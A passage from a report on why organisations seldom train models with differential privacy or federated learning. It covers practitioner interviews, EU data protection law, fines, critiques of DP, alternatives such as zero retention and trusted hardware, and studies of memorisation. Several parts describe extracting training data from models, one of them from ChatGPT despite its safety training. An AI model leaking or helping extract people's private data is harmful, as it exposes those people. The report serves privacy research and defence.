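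Lee and colleagues also point out that a privacy mistake can become a scandal, while good practice rarely gets attention outside a small circle of specialists. Customers can't reward privacy protections they can't see, and nobody can tell from using a keyboard whether its maker added noise during training.

These interviews probably make companies look more careful than they are, because the researchers recruited people who had already taken part in discussions about privacy. The participants were also talking about privacy work in general, including simple tasks such as removing names from customer records. The study documents the pressures on anyone who might propose privacy-preserving training, but it doesn't describe a company that considered DP and rejected it.

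Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, asked more specifically about attacks on models, including attacks that extract training data. They interviewed 21 people, mostly data scientists and engineers, recruited through an advertisement on the freelancing site Upwork that didn't mention security. Nearly half didn't know about such attacks, and only one had ever built a defence.

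Nobody had asked the data scientists to defend against these attacks. Their clients and managers set the requirements for each project and rarely knew about the attacks, and their compliance courses covered passwords and phishing. Responsibility was also unclear, as data scientists tended to assume that the security team would handle it. A client who can query a model may be able to extract data from it without breaking into any system. One manager's bank let clients query models trained on sensitive financial data. The manager thought the security team was handling this risk, but had never worked on a project with that team.

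A participant who worked in defence, where such attacks are a constant concern, thought that protecting against them properly would take three or four very expensive specialists and millions of dollars a year. Another said that a bank would not accept a less accurate model, because every loss of accuracy costs it money. But one participant thought that customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could make the whole project collapse. This fits the example in that people become willing to pay for protection once they would bear the loss themselves.

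For nearly half of these people, the immediate reason was that they had never heard of the attack, not that they had judged a defence too expensive. However, people in companies tend to learn what they are paid to learn. One participant had obtained security certificates to reassure big clients, but no client had asked for anything similar about attacks on models. Several participants said they would look for a defence in the software they already used, so free tools such as DPTrainer may make protection cheaper even where companies have little incentive to use it.

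Mink and colleagues asked about every kind of attack on models, including some that DP is not meant to stop, such as inputs designed to fool a model. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about privacy than about model security in general.

### Hospitals and banks that could train together

In cross-silo FL, by contrast, organisations train a joint model, and each partner's data improve it for everyone else. A partner may therefore worry about contributing more than it gains.

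For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people between May and September 2025. Some worked at hospitals, banks and similar organisations, some at platforms (companies and groups that provide the software and support), and some were researchers. Kuo, Yadav and Smith then compared the problems the interviewees described with the topics of the 200 most cited papers on cross-silo federated learning.

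The papers concentrated on reducing the traffic between partners and on handling partners whose data differ. Hardly anyone interviewed complained about traffic, since most projects were small. One researcher described datasets of dozens to perhaps a few hundred records per institution. Interviewees talked much more about organisations that had never heard of federated learning, about who should coordinate a project, and about the law.

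The comparison probably exaggerates the mismatch. In each of six areas, Kuo and colleagues picked the most frequent topic in the papers and the most frequent topic in the interviews, which tends to select topics on which the two groups differ. They also counted papers by keywords in the abstracts. Still, the method alone can't easily explain why researchers have written so much about problems that few practitioners mention.

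Some projects had no business case. One researcher who had built a fraud-detection prototype believed it failed because the researchers wanted it more than the company did. The company wouldn't even disclose its fraud rate, so the team used typical industry figures. Other organisations saw little reason to replace systems that already worked. Clients also wanted federated learning to match a model trained on everyone's data in one place, even when they could never have pooled the data. That comparison makes federated learning look like a loss of accuracy, when the realistic alternative is a model trained on one organisation's data alone.

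A rough calculation supports the fear that partners with less data will gain more. Suppose that a model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of fraud cases it learns from, and that a bank with 10,000 cases trains a model jointly with a bank that has 100. The large bank's error falls by about 0.5%, and the small bank's falls by 90%. If they compete for customers, the large bank has given a rival a fraud detector as good as its own and gained almost nothing.

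Kuo and colleagues found that collaborations tend to form between organisations of similar size, which contribute about equally and share the finished model. This arrangement is simple and seems fair, but it excludes the small hospitals and banks that would benefit most. Researchers have formulas for measuring and rewarding each partner's contribution, but the organisations didn't use them. In the one real case that came up, academics calculated the contributions separately from the partners' own system.

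Partners also rely on contracts and on a coordinator they trust. Everyone interviewed described projects in which contracts cover matters such as data, training, model use and penalties for violations. In every deployed system, a single organisation handled the contracts and combined the updates. One participant from finance said outside partners refused to talk to each other and would deal only with the participant's organisation.

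This arrangement removes much of the demand for the other protective techniques. Secure aggregation hides each partner's update from the server, but here the partners already trust whoever runs the server and can sue if that trust is misplaced. A participant from one health-care platform said the platform wasn't using privacy-enhancing technologies because its collaborations didn't require them. Accreditation, good governance and a promise that no data would leave the site were enough to reassure partners.

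Contracts are a sensible, cheap choice for the organisations that sign them, but patients aren't party to them. A contract can set penalties for a hospital that misuses the model, but it can't stop the model from memorising a patient's record, and the patient may never find out. Again, most of the harm would fall on people who don't choose the level of protection.

### What the law rewards now

Companies do privacy work mainly to comply with the law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that trains on personal data needs a legal basis, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the harm to people's rights. It must use no more data than necessary and keep it secure. It must also build data protection into its systems, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. None of these duties specifically requires DP, FL or secure aggregation,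 and a company can argue that these techniques cost too much.

The maximum fine for lacking a legal basis is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for failing to build in protection is half that. A regulator could also treat a leak as a breach of the basic principle of data security, which carries the higher maximum. But how likely a company is to pay a fine matters more than the fine's possible size.

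The GDPR also gives companies an incentive, because it doesn't apply to anonymous information. If a model counts as anonymous, its owner can use or sell it without applying data protection law to the model itself. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national regulators agree on how to apply the law, set out the conditions for this in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Ireland's regulator had asked for the opinion because the national authorities had no common position.

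The Board concluded that a model's weights can retain personal data that someone could later extract, so a model is not always anonymous just because it contains only numbers. A developer who claims that a model is anonymous must show that, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that person's data from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators should consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including its cost and the time it would take. A public model must therefore withstand a wider range of methods than one that only a company's employees can access.

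The Board then lists evidence that regulators can examine, including how the developer chose and filtered the data, the training method, limits on the model's outputs, and tests against known attacks such as membership inference, which tries to work out whether someone's record was in the training data. The Board names DP as an example of an effective training method. No item is decisive, and passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tested. If a developer can't document its claim, a regulator may find that it broke its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if no one has ever extracted anything from the model.

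DP suits this test well because its guarantee also holds for every person in the data. But the Board doesn't say what epsilon would be low enough. An epsilon of 1 is a strong argument for anonymity if the guarantee covers everything a person contributed. An epsilon of 8 guarantees so little that the developer would have to rely mainly on attack tests, which it could run without DP.

A company therefore can't know in advance whether a regulator will accept its model, which lowers the expected benefit. If the $4 million benefit in the illustrative example depends on a regulator agreeing that the model is anonymous, and the company puts the chance of that at one in four, the benefit is worth $1 million on average. Adding the $1 million saved on leaks brings the total to $2 million, which is still less than the $3 million cost.

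If a company trained a model on personal data unlawfully but then made the model anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier violation should not affect the later use of the model. The company could still face a fine for the training. But a company that has spent heavily on a model and isn't sure it had the right to use all the data could treat DP as a kind of insurance.

Companies that rely on legitimate interest also have some incentive to use these methods, though a weaker one. They must show that no less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. If privacy-preserving training came close to ordinary training in accuracy, a regulator could reasonably ask why a company hadn't used it. This argument is easier to make for simple sorting tasks, where DP reduces accuracy only slightly, than for general-purpose language models.

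In July 2026 the Board adopted a draft of *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which would update the 2014 advice on anonymity that Opinion 28/2024 relied on. Under the draft, data would safely count as anonymous if nobody could isolate one person's record, link it to other data or infer something about the person from it. Data that fail one of these criteria could still be found anonymous after further analysis. The final text may differ, because the draft was open to public consultation until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026).

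The draft also reflects a 2025 judgment by the EU's highest court, under which the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. Suppose a hospital sends patient records without names to an independent research institute. If the institute has no realistic way of identifying the patients, the records may be anonymous for the institute. But if a company processes the records on the hospital's behalf, their status depends on whether the hospital can identify the patients.

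This distinction could matter for FL, though its effect is uncertain. A coordinator that combines updates only on the hospitals' instructions would be working on their behalf. If a hospital could link its update to particular patients, the update would then be personal data for the coordinator too, even if the coordinator couldn't identify anyone. Hiding the updates with secure aggregation might therefore bring no legal advantage, and the partners would have one less reason to pay for it. A proposed change to the GDPR's definition of personal data could alter this again, though the EDPB opposed it, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*.

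### Whether anyone has paid for a leak

European regulators impose large fines on technology companies, but there seems to be no prominent case of one fining a developer because a model leaked its training data. In September 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large US technology companies in the EU, fined Google €403 million over location data (Stanciuc 2026, *Ireland’s data watchdog has fined Google €403M over location data*). That fine was for how Google itself handled the data, not for anything a model revealed.

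The cybersecurity company Surfshark counted ten AI-related cases since 2022 in which regulators or courts had penalised seven large technology companies. The Lithuanian news site 15min, in *Technologijų milžinėms skirta per 3 mlrd. eurų vertės nuobaudų už DI pažeidimus*, put the total at more than €3 billion. Surfshark sells privacy products and benefits from alarming totals, and this one mixes regulators' fines with court cases. The reasons for the penalties are more informative than the total. Nearly all the cases were about training models without proper consent or another legal basis, according to the Polish newspaper Parkiet, in *Ochrona danych albo wyścig AI* (2026), so most of these companies would have paid the same amount if they had trained with DP, as in the last row of the table above.

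The Irish regulator's other work on AI also seems to centre on how companies use data. It temporarily stopped X from training its Grok model on third parties' data, according to Gerke, in *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training*. Its review of five years of supervising AI, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has separate sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on leaks from models. In its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026), it said it had been talking to several global companies about AI agents, personalised tools and the training of related models. Any of this work could still lead to a case about leaks.

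The closest thing to a penalty for leakage may be a 2021 case in which South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab, whose chatbot Iruda had reportedly repeated names and addresses from people's private messages. But the violations mainly involved using the messages without proper consent. Iruda also picked its replies from a store of real messages, so adding noise during training would not have prevented such leaks.

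A smaller fine for a leak, issued by a national authority, could easily have gone unnoticed, but company lawyers don't seem to have a well-known fine to cite that protective training would have prevented. For most companies, the expected fine for leakage is probably close to zero today. One reason may be that leaks are hard to trace. Someone whose phone number appears in a chatbot's answer usually can't tell whether the model memorised it, guessed it or found it on the web.

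### Companies that do gain something

Some companies do use privacy-preserving training, so it must sometimes be worth the money to them. They might gain customers' trust or data that they couldn't otherwise use.

The gain in trust is poorly documented. Nine of the 35 people whom Lee and colleagues interviewed gave business reasons for privacy work. A technical lead at a start-up saw privacy as a way to stand out in a crowded market, and a researcher described clients who worried about AI reading sensitive messages sent to HR. Neither reported winning a contract or charging a higher price because of privacy work, and neither was discussing DP specifically.

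Companies also gain trust more reliably by claiming to protect privacy than by strengthening the protection. Few customers could explain the difference between an epsilon of 1 and an epsilon of 14, and even experts struggle to rank published figures. A company can therefore advertise differential privacy while choosing an epsilon that reduces accuracy by almost nothing. This may be one reason some products have very weak guarantees.

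There is better evidence that these methods give organisations access to data. DP let Microsoft train its SwiftKey keyboard on newer typing data, and FL let the brain-tumour project FeTS use cases from 71 sites. Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people, 11 of whom discussed systems that organisations had successfully deployed. The most successful projects were those where someone urgently needed the data. One participant credited their platform's success to building the technology in response to a need in health care.

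These 11 people are not an ideal sample. Seven worked for platforms, which have an interest in describing successes. The only one from finance said that their organisation had so far matched its data formats only internally, not with outside partners. The study also gives no figures for what anyone earned or saved, so it's unclear whether the gains exceeded the costs. In one project that had not yet reached deployment, the hospitals or other clients had been paid to take part, so someone else was covering part of the cost.

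Access to more data is also mostly a reason to use federated learning, rather than differential privacy. Keeping the records on site, together with a contract, is often enough to make a collaboration acceptable, and the partners have no further reason to add noise. SwiftKey is the clearest case in which differential privacy itself made data usable. For many of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed, privacy meant losing data. One product director complained that a strict policy of deleting former customers' records had removed historical data that the company's analysts needed.

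Kuo and colleagues collected suggestions for where the incentives might work better. Two small competitors could work together against a larger one. Organisations that hold different kinds of data about the same people, such as a bank and a shop, have less reason to fear each other. Projects for the public good may cause fewer disputes about who profits. One researcher expected the first major use in finance to come from two big banks, because a small company would have too little data and influence to persuade anyone else.

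Customers could create the missing incentive by refusing to buy models without a stated guarantee, much as large clients already require security certificates from their suppliers. Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate for defending models against attack, so in 2023 clients who cared about the problem had nothing standard to ask for.

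## Fourth explanation: they protect against the wrong thing

High cost, difficulty and weak incentives can stop a company from buying protection it needs. But some researchers, including several who work on differential privacy (DP), doubt that protective training is the right protection in many cases where people recommend it. They argue that the guarantee is often too weak to mean much, covers the wrong unit, or leaves out most of the training data. If they are right, a company that relies on contracts, deletion or trusted hardware may be handling its real risks sensibly.

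### Guarantees too weak to mean much

*A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Blanco-Justicia et al., 2022) argues that developers keep their models accurate by choosing epsilons so large that the guarantee disappears. This leaves added noise without a useful proof, much like the noise that statistical offices used before DP. Only experiments can then show whether the noise protects anyone, and developers seldom run them. In the paper's experiments, standard techniques against overfitting (when a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones) gave a better balance of accuracy, privacy and computation than DP.

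A variation on the coin-flip survey about drug use shows how little privacy a large epsilon can guarantee. Suppose each participant lies with a probability of one in 2,982. A drug user is then 2,981 times as likely to answer yes as a non-user, so the survey satisfies DP with an epsilon of 8. If the survey published 10,000 named answers, about three would be false.

A neural network trained with DP-SGD at epsilon 8 reveals far less than that survey, but the formal guarantee is the same. In *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*, Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii (2024), who work at Google and have helped build its DP software, say one analyst could easily use up an epsilon of 50 in a single session of normal work. Some computations with that epsilon may be acceptable in practice and others plainly aren't, but they say there is no good vocabulary for telling them apart. If a company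 defends such an epsilon by pointing out that known attacks fail, the formal guarantee adds little to its case.

The best reply is that the noise can protect privacy even when the formal guarantee is too weak to be useful. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr re-tested five defences without formal guarantees. Earlier tests had used weak attacks and reported averages, which hide what happens to the most exposed people in the data. Under stronger attacks aimed at those people, the defences leaked about ten times as much as the earlier tests had suggested. None of them matched well-tuned DP-SGD, even with its epsilon set so high that the guarantee was meaningless.

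This result weakens the claim that simpler techniques do better, but the guarantee itself was still empty. The result also comes from small image classifiers, so it may not carry over to large language models. A company that trains at epsilon 8 is relying on experiments, just as a company using another defence is, so it can't fairly accuse that company of ignoring a proof. This objection doesn't apply to stronger guarantees, such as that of Google's best-protected keyboard models, which have an epsilon of just under 1 for everything a phone contributed.

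### The judgements that DP was meant to replace

Amin and colleagues argue that people who apply differential privacy to real data have to guess what an attacker knows and which facts are sensitive. Differential privacy is attractive partly because it is supposed to make such guesses unnecessary.

One such guess is the cap on how much each person can contribute. A low cap keeps the noise small, but in most real data a few people contribute far more than everyone else, and a low cap cuts off these unusual cases, which may be the interesting ones. Analysts may be tempted to choose the cap by looking at the data without counting that look against the privacy budget. This may well be harmless, but deciding that it is takes the kind of judgement that DP was supposed to make unnecessary.

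The analyst also needs to know which records came from the same person. A company may therefore have to keep email addresses and device numbers alongside the raw data when it could otherwise have deleted them, so DP can increase what a hacker could steal. Identifiers also don't match people one to one. If a website treats each browser cookie as a person, someone who opens a new private window before every embarrassing search counts as many people. The guarantee covers each of them separately, so the most careful users get the weakest protection.

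Organisations also publish exact figures about their data without thinking of them as releases. Amin and colleagues give the example of a system that reports the size of a dataset on disk, rounded to the nearest terabyte. If the dataset is just below a rounding point, one more record is certain to change the published figure. The ratio of probabilities in the definition is then infinite, and so is epsilon. An organisation must either accept an infinite total or decide which releases don't count, and DP has no rule for deciding that.

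These problems are less serious for training than for statistics. In DP-SGD, developers can set the clipping limit without looking at the data. A phone in a federated system can keep its own count of how often it has taken part, so the server doesn't need a list of identifiers. Amin and colleagues don't recommend abandoning DP. They want researchers to explain rigorously what weak forms of it protect, because they think those forms may have benefits that nobody has yet described properly.

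DP also doesn't prevent inference about individuals from general patterns. Suppose a model learns that 95% of people with a certain shopping pattern have diabetes. Anyone who knows a customer's shopping pattern can then be 95% sure that the customer has diabetes, however small epsilon is. DP allows this by design, because the model would have learned the same pattern without that customer's data. The customer may still object to being profiled this way, and adding noise in training doesn't prevent it.

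DP-SGD also doesn't address insecure storage, the threat that worried most of the AI developers in Lee and colleagues' interviews, because the raw data stay in one place. Federated learning (FL) would help with that, but an email provider already holds its users' emails and would gain little from training on their phones. The usual argument for DP-SGD is that it protects the finished model, but that helps only companies whose models might reveal private data to someone who shouldn't see it.

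### Whose secret is it?

A DP guarantee covers one unit, such as a text or a user, but information about a person rarely stays within one text or with one user. Hannah Brown, Katherine Lee and colleagues argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) that this prevents both DP and filtering from guaranteeing a meaningful kind of privacy for language models. Whether a sentence is private depends on who said it, to whom and in what setting, and a training program has no access to most of this information.

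Suppose five people each email a friend about a colleague's cancer, and a model trained on their emails has an epsilon of 1 for everything a single user wrote. Because that limit applies to each writer rather than to the colleague, epsilon for the diagnosis is 5. An observer who was 50% sure of the diagnosis could become 99.3% sure. Protecting each text separately, as VaultGemma does, has the same weakness whenever a fact appears in several texts.

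DP therefore treats repetition as a sign that something is common knowledge. This often works, since a fact in 10,000 documents is usually public. But a rumour about a teenager can spread through a school and appear in hundreds of messages.

A single text can also belong to several people. In a chat with 20 members, a message might count as the sender's data or as everyone's. Suppose the training program may use at most ten messages per person, and all 20 members have written at least ten. If each message counts only for its sender, the program can use 200 messages. If each message counts for all 20 members, everyone reaches the limit after the same ten messages, so the program can use only those. The second rule protects people much better, but it leaves a twentieth of the data for training.

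Researchers have started to work on this. *It's My Data Too* (Arun Ganesh, Ryan McKenna and colleagues, 2025) defines user-level DP for examples that belong to several people and studies how to choose which examples to keep. The approach depends on a list of the people connected to each text, which is easy to make for the members of a chat but hard to make for everyone they talk about.

Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models on text explicitly produced for public use. This would avoid the problem but rule out a keyboard that learns from messages, which is the most successful use of privacy-preserving training so far. Defenders of DP can also point out that it still limits what a model learns from one person's messages, including secrets that appear nowhere else, such as a password. The case for DP is strongest when few people know the secret.

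### Private fine-tuning of public models

Models trained with DP usually need a lot of earlier training without it to be accurate. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022), De, Berrada and colleagues at DeepMind trained models to sort the photos in ImageNet, a standard test collection, into 1,000 categories. At an epsilon of 8, a model trained from scratch was right about 32% of the time, while one that had first trained without DP on a huge collection of other photos was right 86.7% of the time.

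In *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini (2022) object to calling a model private if it was pretrained on public web data and then fine-tuned with differential privacy (DP). The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. It doesn't protect someone whose home address was in the pretraining data, and the model can still reveal that address. Material on the web also isn't necessarily there for anyone to use. It includes leaked documents, posts that people later deleted, and things that others wrote about them. Tramèr and colleagues fear that people who find their own details in a "private" model will stop trusting DP altogether.

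They also question the test results. Web photos contain plenty of cats and trucks, so pretraining on them helps with a benchmark of similar images. Medical scans are much less common on the web, so a hospital may not see the same improvement. The overlap also weakens some of the good results for fine-tuning language models, since the web is full of film reviews like the ones in SST-2. Third, they argue that pretraining helps most with very large models, which people can't run on their own devices. Users then have to send their data to a company's servers, so the technique could reduce privacy overall.

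Defenders have a good answer to the objection about the word "private", provided companies state exactly what the guarantee covers. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model on patient records didn't choose the model's original training data, and the model was already available. But the hospital can control whether its own patients' data leak, and differential privacy limits that leakage. Patient records are also usually more sensitive than web pages.

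*Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (Arun Ganesh, Mahdi Haghifam and colleagues, 2023) proposes that public pretraining helps so much because training has a difficult early phase, which settles the general kind of solution, and an easier phase that refines it. On this account, noise does the most damage in the early phase, so public data are most useful there. The paper also proves that for some learning problems, private training does far worse without any public data. If this holds more widely, refusing public data would mean giving up many private models that are feasible with them.

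A company that builds its own base model has less of an excuse, because it chooses the web pages. It could train on them with DP, as Google did with VaultGemma, and accept a much less accurate model. Or it could use only text that its authors have licensed for reuse. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text, and two models with seven billion weights each, trained on it, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size. Licensed text can still contain personal details, but far fewer people could object that they hadn't consented.

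### What companies do instead

The simplest substitute is not to train on the data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data unless they agree to it. If the company keeps that promise, its models can't memorise those customers' data, and DP would add nothing. The promise doesn't reduce accuracy and is easy to understand, but customers can't easily check it, and OpenAI can't use their data to improve its models. By contrast, OpenAI trains on consumers' ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026).

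Short retention limits what hackers, employees and courts can get. OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats in its copyright lawsuit with the New York Times, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. A company can't hand over chats it hasn't kept. But deleting data doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

Companies also want to keep data to catch people who misuse their models. A hacker can divide an attack into many requests that each look innocent. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for business customers using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI responded in August 2026 with a preview of Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's own systems. If the automated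 check finds a risk, OpenAI receives only a narrow signal, such as the type of activity and how serious it is. Its staff can't read the content unless the customer shares it, for example to appeal.

This system keeps some records even under zero retention. According to the consultancy Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, it encrypts requests that look risky, plus a sample of others, and stores them for 30 days in the customer's own cloud storage. OpenAI also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which US law requires it to report. In its documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models and to keep their content in encrypted logs instead. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the scheme doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

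Anthropic has taken a similar approach. According to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the company announced a system in September 2026 that keeps data in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, and sends alerts directly to the customer.

Differential privacy would be a poor tool for detecting misuse because it would hide the behaviour of individual customers, which a detector has to find. A strict rule about who can see the data makes more sense than adding noise. Private Safety Processing protects only what customers send to a finished model, so it has no effect on what the model learned in training.

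Before training, a company can filter its text by removing phone numbers, account numbers and similar details, as well as duplicate texts, which models are more likely to memorise. Software finds phone numbers easily because they have a standard format, but it is much worse at spotting that "she hasn't told her parents yet" is a secret. Brown and colleagues criticise filtering for this reason, and they also criticise DP.

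Some safeguards work only on the finished model's answers. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* describes training models to refuse requests for private information and letting people ask to have their personal data removed from answers. These measures stop ordinary users from getting the information by asking, but they don't remove it from the weights, so anyone who obtains the weights or finds a way around the refusal may still extract it.

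Most cross-silo projects rely on contracts, which can in principle cover all of these risks but bind only the people who sign them.

### Trusted hardware hides the data from the operator

Trusted hardware gives customers more than a provider's promise of privacy. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains that it separates the company that runs a chip from the one that secures it. The chip can also produce a signed statement identifying the program inside the sealed area, so a phone can check the statement and refuse to send anything to a program it doesn't recognise.

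In November 2026, OpenAI started testing Private Inference, which keeps business customers' requests encrypted except inside sealed hardware, with a small group of customers. Apple, Google and Meta already run AI models this way for some services. Private Inference differs from Private Safety Processing, which depends on who controls the storage and the encryption keys.

The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system that Meta built to summarise WhatsApp messages and found several flaws that broke its privacy protection, which Meta fixed (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). One general weakness is that the signed statement covers only what the chip checks, so an operator could alter an unchecked file that the program reads without the phone detecting the change. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Tetali, who leads the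 OpenAI team that builds such systems, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that they nevertheless give stronger guarantees than a company's policy alone, because outsiders can audit them. Tetali lists software updates and appeals among the unsolved problems.

Trusted hardware hides the data that go into a computation, but even perfect hardware wouldn't limit what the output reveals. If a program inside the sealed area trains an ordinary model on private messages and then releases it, the model can repeat those messages to anyone. The operator never saw the training data, but it too can now try to extract them from the model.

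Google therefore uses both. Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* describes a system that lets Google learn how people use the AI features of Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones, without showing anyone the recordings. The phone encrypts a transcript and uploads it. Inside trusted hardware, a language model assigns the transcript to a category, such as "reminder" or "business meeting". The system then counts the transcripts in each category, limits how much any one user can contribute to the counts, and adds noise. It releases a category only if the noisy count is high enough.

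The last two steps matter because Google's analysts can give the language model any instruction they like. Suppose one of them told it to use any phone number in a recording as the category. Without DP, the results would be a list of phone numbers, even if the hardware worked as intended. With DP, a number that appears in one person's recordings would almost never pass the threshold, while a helpline that thousands of people mention could. Google uses an epsilon of 1 per user to find the categories.

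Tandon also notes known attacks on current hardware. The system is still limited. It runs a model with four billion weights on ordinary processors and handles up to about 100,000 transcripts in a batch. Speed and memory limits make it hard to use models with more than 20 billion weights. Google's new training system for Gboard, which Daly and colleagues describe, uses the same approach but outputs a trained model instead of a table of counts.

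Trusted hardware is therefore a serious alternative to FL and secure aggregation, which also hide data from an operator, but not to DP, which limits what the results reveal about any one person.

### Where no substitute does the same job

Most companies don't need differential privacy for training because they use someone else's model and never train on private data. A company that trains a model only for its own staff, who can already see the records, has little need for it either.

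DP is hard to replace when a model learns from private data and then reaches people whom the company can't control. A keyboard model on millions of phones is the clearest case. The company can delete the messages after training, but anyone with one of the phones can try to extract them from the model's weights. Filters miss secrets that have no standard format, and the company has no contract with strangers who try this. The same applies to a hospital that publishes a model trained on patient records, or a bank that lets clients query a model trained on other clients' transactions. DP is also hard to replace for a chatbot trained on consumers' conversations, although its owner can keep the weights secret and block some requests.

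Regular updates add a risk that none of the substitutes addresses. Suppose a patient withdraws from a study, and the hospital retrains its public model without that patient's records. Someone who has both versions can compare them to look for information about the patient, just as comparing the two published averages revealed how long one patient had stayed. DP limits what such a comparison can reveal, and the privacy accountant can add up the privacy loss over both releases.

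DP also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. A test can show that a model resists today's methods, but once thousands of people have downloaded its weights, a hospital can't take them back, and someone may attack them with better methods in ten years. A guarantee with a small epsilon for each patient would still hold.

These are also the cases where the critics' conditions matter most. The guarantee must cover a person rather than a single text, epsilon has to be close to 1, and the information must not be spread across many other people's data. A hospital with a few hundred patients usually can't bring epsilon close to 1 without ruining the model. Its safest choice is to keep the model inside the hospital, or not to train one at all.

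## Disputed point: how much models leak without protection

All four explanations depend partly on how much an ordinary model reveals about the people whose data trained it. Training without differential privacy (DP) is defensible if leaks are rare and a company can cheaply prevent most of them by removing duplicate texts. If leaks are common, companies are exposing other people to a harm that the companies could reduce.

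Researchers measure leakage in three ways, and a high figure means something different for the people affected in each case.

| Measurement | What the attacker needs | What a success reveals about a person |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation: the model reproduces a piece of its training text | Access to the model, and usually the words that come before the piece | The text itself, which does harm only if it was private |
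| Membership inference: the attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data | Access to the model, and the record | Only that the record was there, which matters if everyone in the dataset has, say, the same illness |
| Recovery of data from federated learning (FL) updates | A position at the server, or another way to see one participant's update | The photos, messages or scans that the participant trained on |

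### Text that models repeat word for word

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, some of them rare and sensitive, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Later work by Carlini's group found that models memorise more when they are larger, when a text occurs more often in the data, and when the attacker supplies more of the preceding text. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training text from various models, and some from ChatGPT despite its safety training, according to *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025). Estimates of the share of training sequences that models memorise range from 0.1% to 10%. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cautions that these are averages for particular models and methods.

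Google's reports on its own models show a steep decline in memorisation. Its usual test gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training data and checks whether it continues with the other 50. *Gemma* (2024) reports rates similar to those of Google's older PaLM models, and some of the memorised text was potentially personal. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports a rate below 0.1%, with personal information in 0.00026% of the memorised data, none of it highly sensitive. The rates in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) are much lower still, and Google found no personal information in the text those models had memorised. The software that looks for personal information tends to flag too much, so a count of zero is good evidence that the memorised text contained no phone numbers or addresses, but not that it contained no secrets told in ordinary words.

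A low average can also hide extreme cases. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got Gemini 2.5 Pro to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word, without getting around any safeguards. Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Most of their experiments with 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. These results don't contradict Google's, because a randomly chosen passage has usually appeared on few web pages, while people have widely copied and quoted Harry Potter.

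A model that reproduces training text hasn't necessarily memorised it, since a good model can complete a common phrase it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it, which the model shouldn't have seen. When the model had to supply the next 10 tokens, it got 7.54% of the training passages right. But the same test would wrongly flag 1.84% of unseen passages as memorised, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be good guessing. When the model had to supply 50 tokens, it reproduced 37 of the training passages and only one of the later ones, which turned out to have been in the training data.

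Long matches are therefore solid evidence, but a model can also memorise text that it will practically never output. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage of *The Da Vinci Code* as memorised if Llama 3.1 70B gave it a higher probability than any passage of a later book by the same author. By that standard the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the rest would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, so someone prompting the model for secrets would never see it. But someone with the weights and a shortlist of guesses, such as possible addresses for one person, could still check whether the model gives one of them a suspiciously high probability.

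Models reproduce much less training text in ordinary use than under deliberate extraction. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, checked the output of three open models against all their training data. A stretch of at least 50 tokens from that data appeared in 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs when the prompt was an everyday sentence, and in 9.0% to 13.6% when the prompt was the beginning of a training document.

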